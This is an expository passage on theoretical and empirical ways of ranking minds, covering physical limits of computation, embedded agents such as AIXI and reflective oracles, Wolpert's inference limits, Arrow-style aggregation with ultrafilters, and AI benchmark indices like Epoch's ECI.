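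The third row comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and uses all the energy in its mass, which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². An operation is an elementary step, such as changing a 0 to a 1. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least h ÷ 4E seconds to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total number of operations per second, because each processor then runs more slowly. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach this limit. An ordinary laptop falls far short of it because almost all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles.

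Bremermann had proposed a similar limit earlier, and according to Lloyd, critics accused him of misinterpreting the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, such as resetting a bit to 0. Flipping a bit is reversible, so in principle it need not waste any energy. In 1973 Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible operations, so Landauer's limit doesn't by itself cap the number of operations.

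Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* notes that black holes reach Bekenstein's limit exactly. The ultimate laptop's memory, about 10³¹ bits, is below the limit.

The ultimate laptop could run a round of AIXItl with t = 1,000,000 and l = 150 in 2.6 seconds, considering only computation time. With l = 200, a round would take 94 million years. Even a computer at the limits of physics could therefore search only among very short programs.

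Physical laws limit how many operations a given mass can perform in a given time, but they don't determine which mass and time to use. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, cites Lloyd's estimate that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits so far. A limit based on the whole universe would rise as the universe ages, and no mind could use all of those operations for its own thinking.

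### Özkural's energy measure

Özkural combines the length of a program with the energy it uses. He defines the energy-bounded complexity of a string of data as the smallest value, over all programs p that produce the string, of

length of p in bits + log₂(energy that p uses)

The formula follows from Levin search. Finding a program of length l this way takes up to about 2ˡ times the energy needed to run it, and the sum in the formula is the logarithm of that product.

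Suppose that one program has 100 bits and uses 2⁴⁰ units of energy, while another has 120 bits and uses 2¹⁰ units. Their values are 140 and 130, so the longer program is better, and Levin search would need about a thousand times less energy to find it than to find the shorter one. Measuring energy in units a thousand times smaller would add about 10 to both values and leave their order unchanged.

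Using Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations for the universe, Özkural also calculates how complex a pattern a learner can be sure of finding. If running the right program took a single operation, a search could take up to 2^(K + 1) operations, where K is the complexity of the pattern. This stays below 10¹²⁰ only if K is at most 397.6 bits, about as much as 50 characters of text. Learners without prior information therefore have no guarantee of finding more complex patterns. Özkural concludes that it is extremely important to learn in steps, with each discovery making the next easier.

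His measure gives the resources needed to find a program that produces given data. It doesn't rank agents by what they achieve, so identifying the best agent for a given amount of energy requires a separate measure of success.

### Why a limit on operations doesn't pick out a program

Genewein and colleagues list the limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Besides the speed of light and the limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein, they include:

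- experiments that take real time because nobody can simulate them precisely enough
- arrangements of matter that are impossible to build with finite space and energy
- imprecise measurements and incomplete knowledge
- problems that need too many steps in the worst case, although approximate solutions are often much easier to find
- statements that a formal system can't prove, and questions that no program can answer

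They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

The travelling-salesman problem shows why. In one second, the ultimate laptop could check every round trip through 42 cities, at one operation per trip. The better program would have enough operations for about 150 cities, but its stored routes would fill the laptop's 10³¹ bits of memory at about 90, even at only ten bits per route. It would still handle more than twice as many cities on the same machine. Lloyd's figures show when each program would run out of time or memory, but not that the better program exists.

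A machine with 10³¹ bits of memory could hold at most about 2 to the power 10³¹ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one program is the best for any given environment and measure of success. But testing the programs one by one would take far more than 10¹²⁰ operations. The best program could also differ between environments, even with the same limit on operations.

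## A greatest mind that is part of its own world

Bounded optimality takes account of the machine an agent runs on, but it keeps that machine separate from the environment. AIXI is separate too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI's actions can change its environment, but the environment can't change the rule AIXI uses to choose them. A real mind runs on a brain or a computer that the rest of the world can damage, copy or inspect. An agent is embedded if its environment computes it and can change it.

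### Why AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI

AIXI considers only environments that a program could run. No program can compute AIXI's actions, so no program could run a world that contained AIXI. If AIXI were part of a world, its hypotheses would therefore not include the true description of that world.

Adding more powerful hypotheses doesn't automatically solve this. As Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. If AIXI considered more powerful environments, AIXI itself would usually become harder to compute and would still not be among its own hypotheses.

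AIXI is also too large to be part of a world like ours. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes an agent as a small automaton inside a world that can simulate any algorithm. The agent has a finite number of internal states, which limits what it can do. AIXI weighs infinitely many hypotheses, so no such automaton could be AIXI.

Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory. For example, it might sell the parts of its own computer and expect to keep thinking.

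### Two AIXIs playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are AIXIs. Each player's environment consists of the rules and the other player. Both players are uncomputable, so neither has a hypothesis that describes the other. The usual proof that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions requires the true environment to have positive weight, so it doesn't apply to either player.

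The players could not both become certain of each other's moves and be right. The first would copy the move it expected, and the second would play the opposite of the move it expected. If the first expected heads, it would play heads, but the second, expecting this, would play tails, and the first player's prediction would be wrong.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding each player's policy to the other's hypotheses can go on forever. Adding the first player's policy to the second's hypotheses changes what the second believes, which may change its best policy. The first player's hypotheses may not include this new policy, and adding it may change the first player's best policy in turn. The players need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents who use that class.

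Finding a large class of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem. A player has a grain of truth if it gives the other players' actual policies a positive probability. Leike and colleagues describe a small class that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a particular round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. One policy has no such round, so it never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these policies, its best reply is also in the class. But adding "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property, because the best reply may then lie outside the class.

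### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, the device that can give AIQI its grain of truth. The oracle takes questions of the form "Does program T print a 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle.

This seems to invite a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, and then print whichever the oracle calls less likely. A definite answer would always be wrong, just as a definite prediction is always wrong in Putnam's construction. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox by following three rules:

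- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p, it answers no.
- Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose at random.

For the paradoxical program, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case where the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

The same method works for matching pennies. Suppose the first player asks whether the second shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The second asks the same about the first and does the opposite. If the first showed heads more than half the time, the second would always show tails, so the first would always show tails too, contradicting the assumption. A similar argument rules out less than half. Both players therefore show heads exactly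 half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own policy.

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. The program that approximates it builds a table of rough answers to the first k questions and checks the table by running the programs in those questions for k steps. It then tries to extend the table to the next question with greater precision. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and tries a different table. There are only finitely many tables of each size, so the program eventually settles on one of each size.

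With such an oracle, the class of environments can include its own best agents. Leike and colleagues define the class as every environment that a program can compute with the oracle's help. When a program stops producing output, the oracle fills in the missing probability. The mixture of all these environments also belongs to the class.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. If their values are V₁ and V₂, it asks whether a program that prints a 1 with probability

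(V₁ − V₂ + 1) ÷ 2

does so more than half the time. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the agent may take either action. The agent therefore never has to recognise a tie, which was one of the obstacles to approximating AIXI.

The hypotheses of this reflective version of AIXI include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. The solution also changes what it means to be the best agent. An agent's environment now includes others that may be "of equal power" (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*), and its best policy depends on theirs. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player wins half the rounds, so the results don't rank one above the other.

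A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents that have dogmatic priors and don't know they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each believes that deviating from its current policy would probably lead to hell.

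An older theorem by Kalai and Lehrer shows that if all the agents are Bayesian, know this about each other, and know which game they are repeating, their play approaches equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that don't know the game but explore by Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

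### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it treats its own policy as separate from the environment. Meulemans and colleagues put the agent and its environment into a single hypothesis, which they call a universe. The agent predicts its own next action as well as the next percept, and it learns about itself from what it does. It uses these predictions to choose its actions.

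The agent's hypotheses include all computable universes. Meulemans and colleagues define a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, to cover universes that contain the agent itself. It can make consistent predictions about agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. If the agent gives the true universe a positive weight, its predictions converge on the truth, even while other agents are still learning.

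When an agent is part of its own world, evidence about itself can also be evidence about others. Suppose two agents each have a 1,000-bit program. Describing both programs would take about 2,000 bits if they were unrelated, but might take only 1,010 if they were identical. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives much more weight to a universe with two copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

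This can change which action looks best. Suppose that two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does, so the theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. If the other agent does the same thing with probability s, the expected reward is 0.6s for cooperating and 1 − 0.8s for defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Two identical copies always act alike, so evidential decision theory recommends that both cooperate, and each earns 0.6 instead of 0.2.

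Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason evidentially. If the true universe is among their hypotheses, their play converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Under additional conditions, play approaches an equilibrium based on the true similarities.

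Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealised agents could set a "gold standard" for learning among several agents. However, reaching an equilibrium is a weaker achievement than holding the top rank, because an agent in a subjective equilibrium acts well given its own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions it never takes.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to make AIXI predict itself. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Ordinary AIXI treats actions only as inputs to each hypothesis, whereas joint AIXI also gives a hypothesis more weight when it predicts them well. A hypothesis can therefore make up for poor predictions of the agent's rewards by predicting its actions well.

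They show that this can go wrong in a trivial environment where the reward always equals the action, which is 0 or 1. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the predictor never fully learns this rule. However many rounds it has seen, there are later rounds in which the probability it gives the correct reward is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that probability were 0.99 in 1,000 such rounds, the probability it gives to all 1,000 correct rewards together would be about 0.00004. Over the whole infinite sequence, this joint probability falls to zero. By contrast, the joint probability that ordinary AIXI gives to the correct rewards never falls below the starting weight of the true environment.

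The theorem holds for actions that an adversary chooses. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the theorem doesn't prove that it behaves badly. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, provided the interaction never ends. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem. They consider reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach, but it still assumes unlimited computation, and they don't know how it would treat improvements to its own program.

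### The best program to place in the world

Orseau and Ring remove the separation completely. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, and then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. Their definition of the best agent is the program π₁, of at most l bits, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

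Here πₜ is whatever the world has turned the agent into by step t, and ρ is the probability of that result, given the earlier steps. The function u gives the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula adds up expected utility over the agent's whole future. It has no separate actions or observations, because everything the agent does or perceives is a change in the world.

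Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a pattern of cells in a small square, and part of the pattern is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent may need to detect and avoid them.

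A square of 10 by 10 cells has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible starting patterns. Suppose one pattern survives for 50 steps in a calm world and 10 in a dangerous one, while another survives for 20 steps in both. If the worlds are equally likely and every step counts equally, the first pattern is better, with 30 expected steps against 20. If the calm world has a probability of 0.2, the second is better, with 20 expected steps against 18. The best program still depends on a prior, which is now part of ρ. Hibbard points out that the framework has no equation for calculating ρ, because it includes no assumption about what the agent observes.

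Once ρ, u and the weights are fixed, a best program exists, because there are finitely many programs of at most l bits. Unlike AIXI, this program can run inside its world. The world also determines how much computation the agent gets, so nobody has to choose a time limit. The agent can protect its memory or improve the hardware it runs on, and both count towards its value.

The tradeoff is that the definition doesn't keep a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. The length limit applies only at the start, and after that the agent may grow, move or merge with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring note that πₜ could even be defined to cover the whole environment. This makes it hard to say which later achievements belong to the agent.

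A high value also no longer requires much thought, because the definition identifies the best thing to put into the world, which need not be a mind. If the goal is to have as many live cells as possible, a pattern that keeps sending out gliders may score well without perceiving anything. If the world already contains a powerful computer that obeys any message it receives, the best program may be a short message to that computer. Wyeth and Hutter make a related criticism. They accept that the definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

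An embedded agent also has to reason about its own future versions. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in a model based on formal logic. They found that a naive method can lead an agent to put off an important task for ever, because every version may reason that a later one will do it.

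### Worlds that read the program

If the environment can read an agent's code, it can reward or punish the code itself. Orseau and Ring point out that for each agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no program can do at least as well as every other in all such environments.

Two programs that always choose the same actions can have different values here, unlike in the environments considered earlier. Adding a do-nothing instruction to the punished program could raise its reward from 0 to 1, even though it would still make the same decisions. A ranking that includes these environments therefore has to compare programs instead of policies.

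Giving simpler environments more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An environment that punishes one particular 1,000-bit program has to recognise that program. If the program has no shorter description, the environment needs about 1,000 bits itself, so its weight under a simplicity prior is tiny. An environment that punishes a 20-bit program could have a weight of around one in a million. But a different universal prior could give any one of these environments most of the weight.

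One could also exclude environments that treat two programs differently even though the programs make the same decisions. This would be reasonable in a measure of intelligence, since adding a useless instruction doesn't make a mind more intelligent. But it would still allow some environments that read an agent's program, because they respond only to the decision the agent will make.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

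Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. According to evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the player should take one. Taking one box remains better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. According to causal decision theory, the choice can't change what is already in the box. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so the player should take both.

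Players who take one box end up much richer on average. A defender of taking both can reply that the predictor gave those players a better opportunity, which they didn't fully use. The one-box player ranks higher if the test is average winnings, but the two-box player ranks higher if the test is whether each player made the best of the boxes in front of them. More computation doesn't settle which test is right, because both sides agree on the probabilities and the amounts.

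Orseau and Ring's definition avoids part of the dispute because it evaluates the program from the moment someone places it in the world. If the predictor reads the program after that, choosing a program that takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so both theories recommend that program. If the predictor filled the boxes before anyone chose the program, the theories disagree again, so which mind counts as best can depend on when the comparison starts.

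In a repeated game, AIXI might learn to take one box without understanding the predictor. Its hypotheses include a simple program that fills the opaque box after each choice, and this program would produce much the same rewards as the predictor. If AIXI could see the million before choosing, that hypothesis would no longer fit, and AIXI would have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Wolpert's limits on inference

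A predictor inside the world faces limits of its own. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives them from a definition of an inference device that covers prediction, observation and memory. He considers every complete history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device has a setup, such as the program and data loaded into a computer, and a yes-or-no conclusion. Both are facts about the universe that contains the device.

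A device infers a quantity if, for each value K, it has a setup with which it correctly answers "Does this quantity have the value K?" in every possible history that includes that setup.

Wolpert showed that no device can infer everything. For example, a device can't correctly answer the question "Will this device conclude no?" If it concludes yes, it is wrong because it didn't conclude no, and if it concludes no, it is wrong because it did. The result holds under any laws of physics and for any computer, however powerful, even if someone loads the correct answer into the device beforehand. Wolpert presents it as a limited refutation of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that sufficient knowledge of the present would make the future perfectly predictable.

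Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, including one that a given device can't infer, there is a possible device that infers it. So if we ranked one device at least as high as another only when it inferred everything the other did, no possible device would be greatest.

Two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent. Suppose someone sets the first to answer "Does the second conclude yes?" and the second to answer "Does the first conclude no?" The first is right only if the conclusions match, and the second is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Independence matters because this contradiction arises only if both setups can occur in the same history.

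Wolpert also defines strong inference, modelled on a universal Turing machine's ability to run any other machine's program. One device strongly infers another if it can bring about any setup of the other and correctly answer any question about the resulting conclusion. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) repeats the theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other. This holds even if their setups are not independent, because the first device can force the second into the setup that produces the contradiction. So a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

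These theorems concern guaranteed answers, so they don't rule out a predictor that is right 99% of the time. A reflective agent in matching pennies can assign exactly the right probability, 1/2, to its opponent's next move and still lose half the rounds. At most one device can strongly infer all the others, but the theorem doesn't show that any universe contains such a device, and even that device could not infer its own conclusion.

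## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

Most of the definitions so far start from a list of each system's results, one for each task, environment or goal, and need a rule for ranking systems by these lists. Suppose two systems, P and Q, take three tests marked out of 100.

| | Proofs | Programming | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Q | 60 | 70 | 60 |

If proofs count for 60% of the total and the other tests for 20% each, P wins by 72 to 62. If persuasion counts for 60% instead, Q wins by 62 to 48. The ranking depends on the weights, as it did for Ana and Carla. The universal prior is one such set of weights.

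Instead of averaging, the rule could score each system by its weakest result, which would favour Q by 60 to 30, or by its strongest, which would favour P by 90 to 70.

The units in which scores are expressed can also change which system has the higher average. Suppose that system R answers 99% of the questions on one test correctly and 50% on another, while S answers 98% and 52%. S has the higher average, 75% against 74.5%, but R makes half as many mistakes on the first test. Replacing each score p with its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), gives that difference more weight, because log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. R then has the higher average, 2.30 against 1.99.

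### Letting the tasks vote

Counting which system wins each task avoids the problem of units, but the results can go round in a circle. Suppose that three systems finish in these places:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

If mind A beats mind B on two out of three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, a majority vote across the tasks gives no winner.

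The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have serious problems too. His theorem concerns rules that combine the rankings of finitely many voters into one group ranking of at least three options. If the group prefers x to y whenever every voter does, and the group's order of x and y depends only on how the voters order those two, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which the group always agrees with one particular voter. The theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use how far one option leads another as well as the order, which is also why they depend on the units.

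Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, applies this theory to agents. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents collects more reward in it, or for a tie. Small leads count as much as large ones. Alexander defends this by noting that every environment has a counterpart that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times larger.

A dictator here would be a single environment that decided every comparison, which would make a poor measure of intelligence. Alexander considers only deterministic agents and environments. For any such agent and environment, a second agent could earn the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions in order and ignoring everything it observes.

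Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to infinitely many voters. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that the rules satisfying both conditions then correspond to objects called ultrafilters. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters are winning blocs, subject to four requirements:

1. The empty set does not win.
2. Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins.
3. The voters that two winning blocs have in common form a winning bloc.
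4. For every set of voters, either that set wins or the set of all other voters does.

Agent A outranks agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. This relation can't form a cycle. If A beats B in one winning bloc and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment that the two blocs share. By the third requirement, those shared environments also form a winning bloc, so A outranks C. Any two agents are comparable, because exactly one of the three possible votes (for A, for B or for a tie) comes from a winning bloc.

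The requirements also explain why a finite set of environments always has a dictator. Whenever a winning bloc splits into two parts, one part wins. With eight environments, repeated halving would leave a winning bloc of four, then of two, and finally a single environment that wins on its own, which is the dictator. With infinitely many environments, the splitting need never reach a single one. Mathematicians call an ultrafilter with no dictator a free ultrafilter.

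Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide a comparison, since repeatedly splitting the set would produce a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. An agent could fail in the first billion environments on the list and still outrank one that succeeded in all of them. Real tests contain finitely many tasks, so no test result could settle such a comparison. The Legg–Hutter score has the opposite bias. Alexander points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

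Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that no explicit example is possible. Either the even-numbered environments win or the odd-numbered ones do, and the four requirements don't determine which. Choosing the even numbers settles some other cases but leaves open whether the multiples of four win, and there are more such sets than even an infinite list could contain. The existence proof shows that these choices can be made consistently, but it gives no rule for making them. Alexander thinks this partly vindicates scholars who believe that intelligence can't be defined.

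These unspecified choices can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose that the first observation in every environment is a number, and that agent A earns 1 when the number is even and 0 when it is odd, while agent B does the reverse. A outranks B if the even environments form a winning bloc, and B outranks A otherwise. A third agent could read the first number and then copy whichever of A and B does well there, earning 1 in every environment. Yet Alexander proves that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members, which is a serious weakness in a measure of general ability. If the even environments form a winning bloc, for example, the team ties with A, even though it does as well as A in every even environment and better in every odd one.

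Alexander's ranking of two agents can reverse under a different ultrafilter or a different list of environments, and he doesn't claim to have found the one correct ranking. If environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops once it has earned a total of 1 might count as more or less intelligent than a version that carries on, depending on how much risk one accepts. He treats the ultrafilter as a single parameter that covers such choices, including how to discount later rewards.

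### The general factor in human test scores

The weights given to different tests matter less when the same people do well on all of them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. They summarise it with a general factor, usually written g, which is roughly the weighted total of test scores that captures as much of the differences between people as possible.

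If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, a single total can capture this share of the differences:

(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For ten tests with correlations of 0.4, the share is 46%. The average of any five tests then correlates at about 0.77 with the average of the other five. Someone who ranks high on one selection of tests will usually rank high on another, so in this population a single score is a useful summary even if nobody can justify the exact weights.

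The correlations don't prove that all the tests measure one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they could also arise if each test drew on many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 equally important abilities, and each test uses 40 of them at random. Two tests will share 16 on average, which gives a correlation of 16/40, or 0.4. The ten tests would then have a general factor even though there was no general ability.

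Whatever its cause, g describes how the members of one population differ. Pocket calculators are perfect at arithmetic and can't read, so adding enough of them to the population would make the correlation between arithmetic and reading negative. An ability that everyone in the population has to the same degree doesn't affect g. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face, so a test of this would hardly separate people, but it might separate people from machines. Human abilities may rise and fall together because human brains share a basic design and a long evolutionary history, so minds with other designs need not show the same pattern.

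### Capability and generality

*General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) proposes two measures, capability and generality, that can be calculated for a single agent without comparing it to a population. Both are based on how often the agent succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty. Capability is the total success over all levels. Generality is high if the agent succeeds at nearly everything up to some level and fails at nearly everything beyond it.

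| | Success at levels 1 to 5 | Success at levels 6 to 10 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| G | 50% | 50% | 5 |

F and G have the same capability, but F is much more general. G might solve every problem of some kinds, however hard, and none of any other kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality in people, other animals and AI systems, and found that some very specialised agents have high capability.

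Generality alone doesn't measure intelligence, because an agent that could do all the easiest tasks and nothing else would be perfectly general. Measuring both capability and generality gives only a partial order. If one agent is more capable and the other more general, neither ranks above the other. The results also depend on how difficulty is measured, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is harder than recognising a face for most people but was far easier for early computers. A system that looks general on a scale based on what humans find difficult may therefore look specialised on another scale.

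### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already encountered. He thinks that adding up skills measures the wrong thing, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

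If one system needs ten games to become good at an unfamiliar board game and another needs ten million, Chollet's definition ranks the first higher, provided they started with similar knowledge. The table of AIXI's moves would rank low by this definition, because all its skill comes from the entries someone wrote into it.

Chollet's definition still averages over tasks. His formula weights each task by its value, and he recommends comparing machines with people only on a range of tasks that suits humans. Two systems could also learn different subjects at different speeds, so measuring learning instead of skill doesn't by itself produce one scale.

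Chollet's paper introduced a set of visual puzzles called ARC, whose latest version, ARC-AGI-3, tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a proprietary harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. The comparison of actions leaves out most of the model's experience, which under Chollet's definition includes its training as well as its moves in the puzzle. The benchmark's organisers said that near-perfect scores do not prove general intelligence, since the closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

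Other games give mixed evidence. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark built on a complex board game, whose results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The second result shows that skill rose quickly between generations of models, which is different from one model learning quickly as it plays.

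### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the index compares models indirectly. If models X and Y took one benchmark, and Y and Z took another, Y's results help place X and Z on the same scale.

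Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each measure depends on the other, but a statistical procedure can estimate both at once, much as one can solve two equations with two unknowns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the approach to item response theory, which is used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

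The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

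| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In log-odds, the equation becomes α(C − D), so near the top of a benchmark a small improvement in score can represent a large difference in capability. This holds only until the benchmark is saturated, when models far above its difficulty all score close to 100% and their scores distinguish them poorly.

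The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, and these two values fix all the other numbers. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", which has to be converted back into expected scores to be interpreted. For example, a model with an ECI of 169 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 169. A model at 174 should score 60% if the benchmark's slope is 0.08 and 74% if it is 0.21.

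The choice of benchmarks affects the scale even though no one sets the weights by hand. If Epoch AI added ten mathematics benchmarks, models that were unusually good at mathematics would tend to rise on the scale. A benchmark also has more influence if its slope is steep and its results contain little noise.

The equation assumes there is one scale. Every slope is positive, so a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If a model with a lower C does better on some benchmark, the procedure can only treat that as noise. A good fit would show that one number predicts most of the results for the models and benchmarks included, much as g does for people, but not that the same number could rank every possible mind.

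Human results are already hard to fit on the same scale as those of AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a blog post that adds human results to the data, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Suppose people beat a model on one such benchmark and the model beats them on an advanced mathematics test. The first result implies people have the higher C, and the second implies the model does. No choice of difficulties or slopes can fit both results. The post therefore extends the equation to four abilities per test-taker. It also cites an analysis by Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that even scores from AI models alone vary along more than one dimension.

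Genewein and colleagues describe this kind of benchmark stitching as a sound framework for extrapolating AI capabilities. It can support a forecast if future models improve in roughly the way past ones did. The comparison with people shows that the forecast could fail if a new kind of system had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to current models.

### Where the leading models change places

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Whether it was the most intelligent depended on the measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared GPT-6 Astra's ECI with that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

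| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering only | 164 | 167 |

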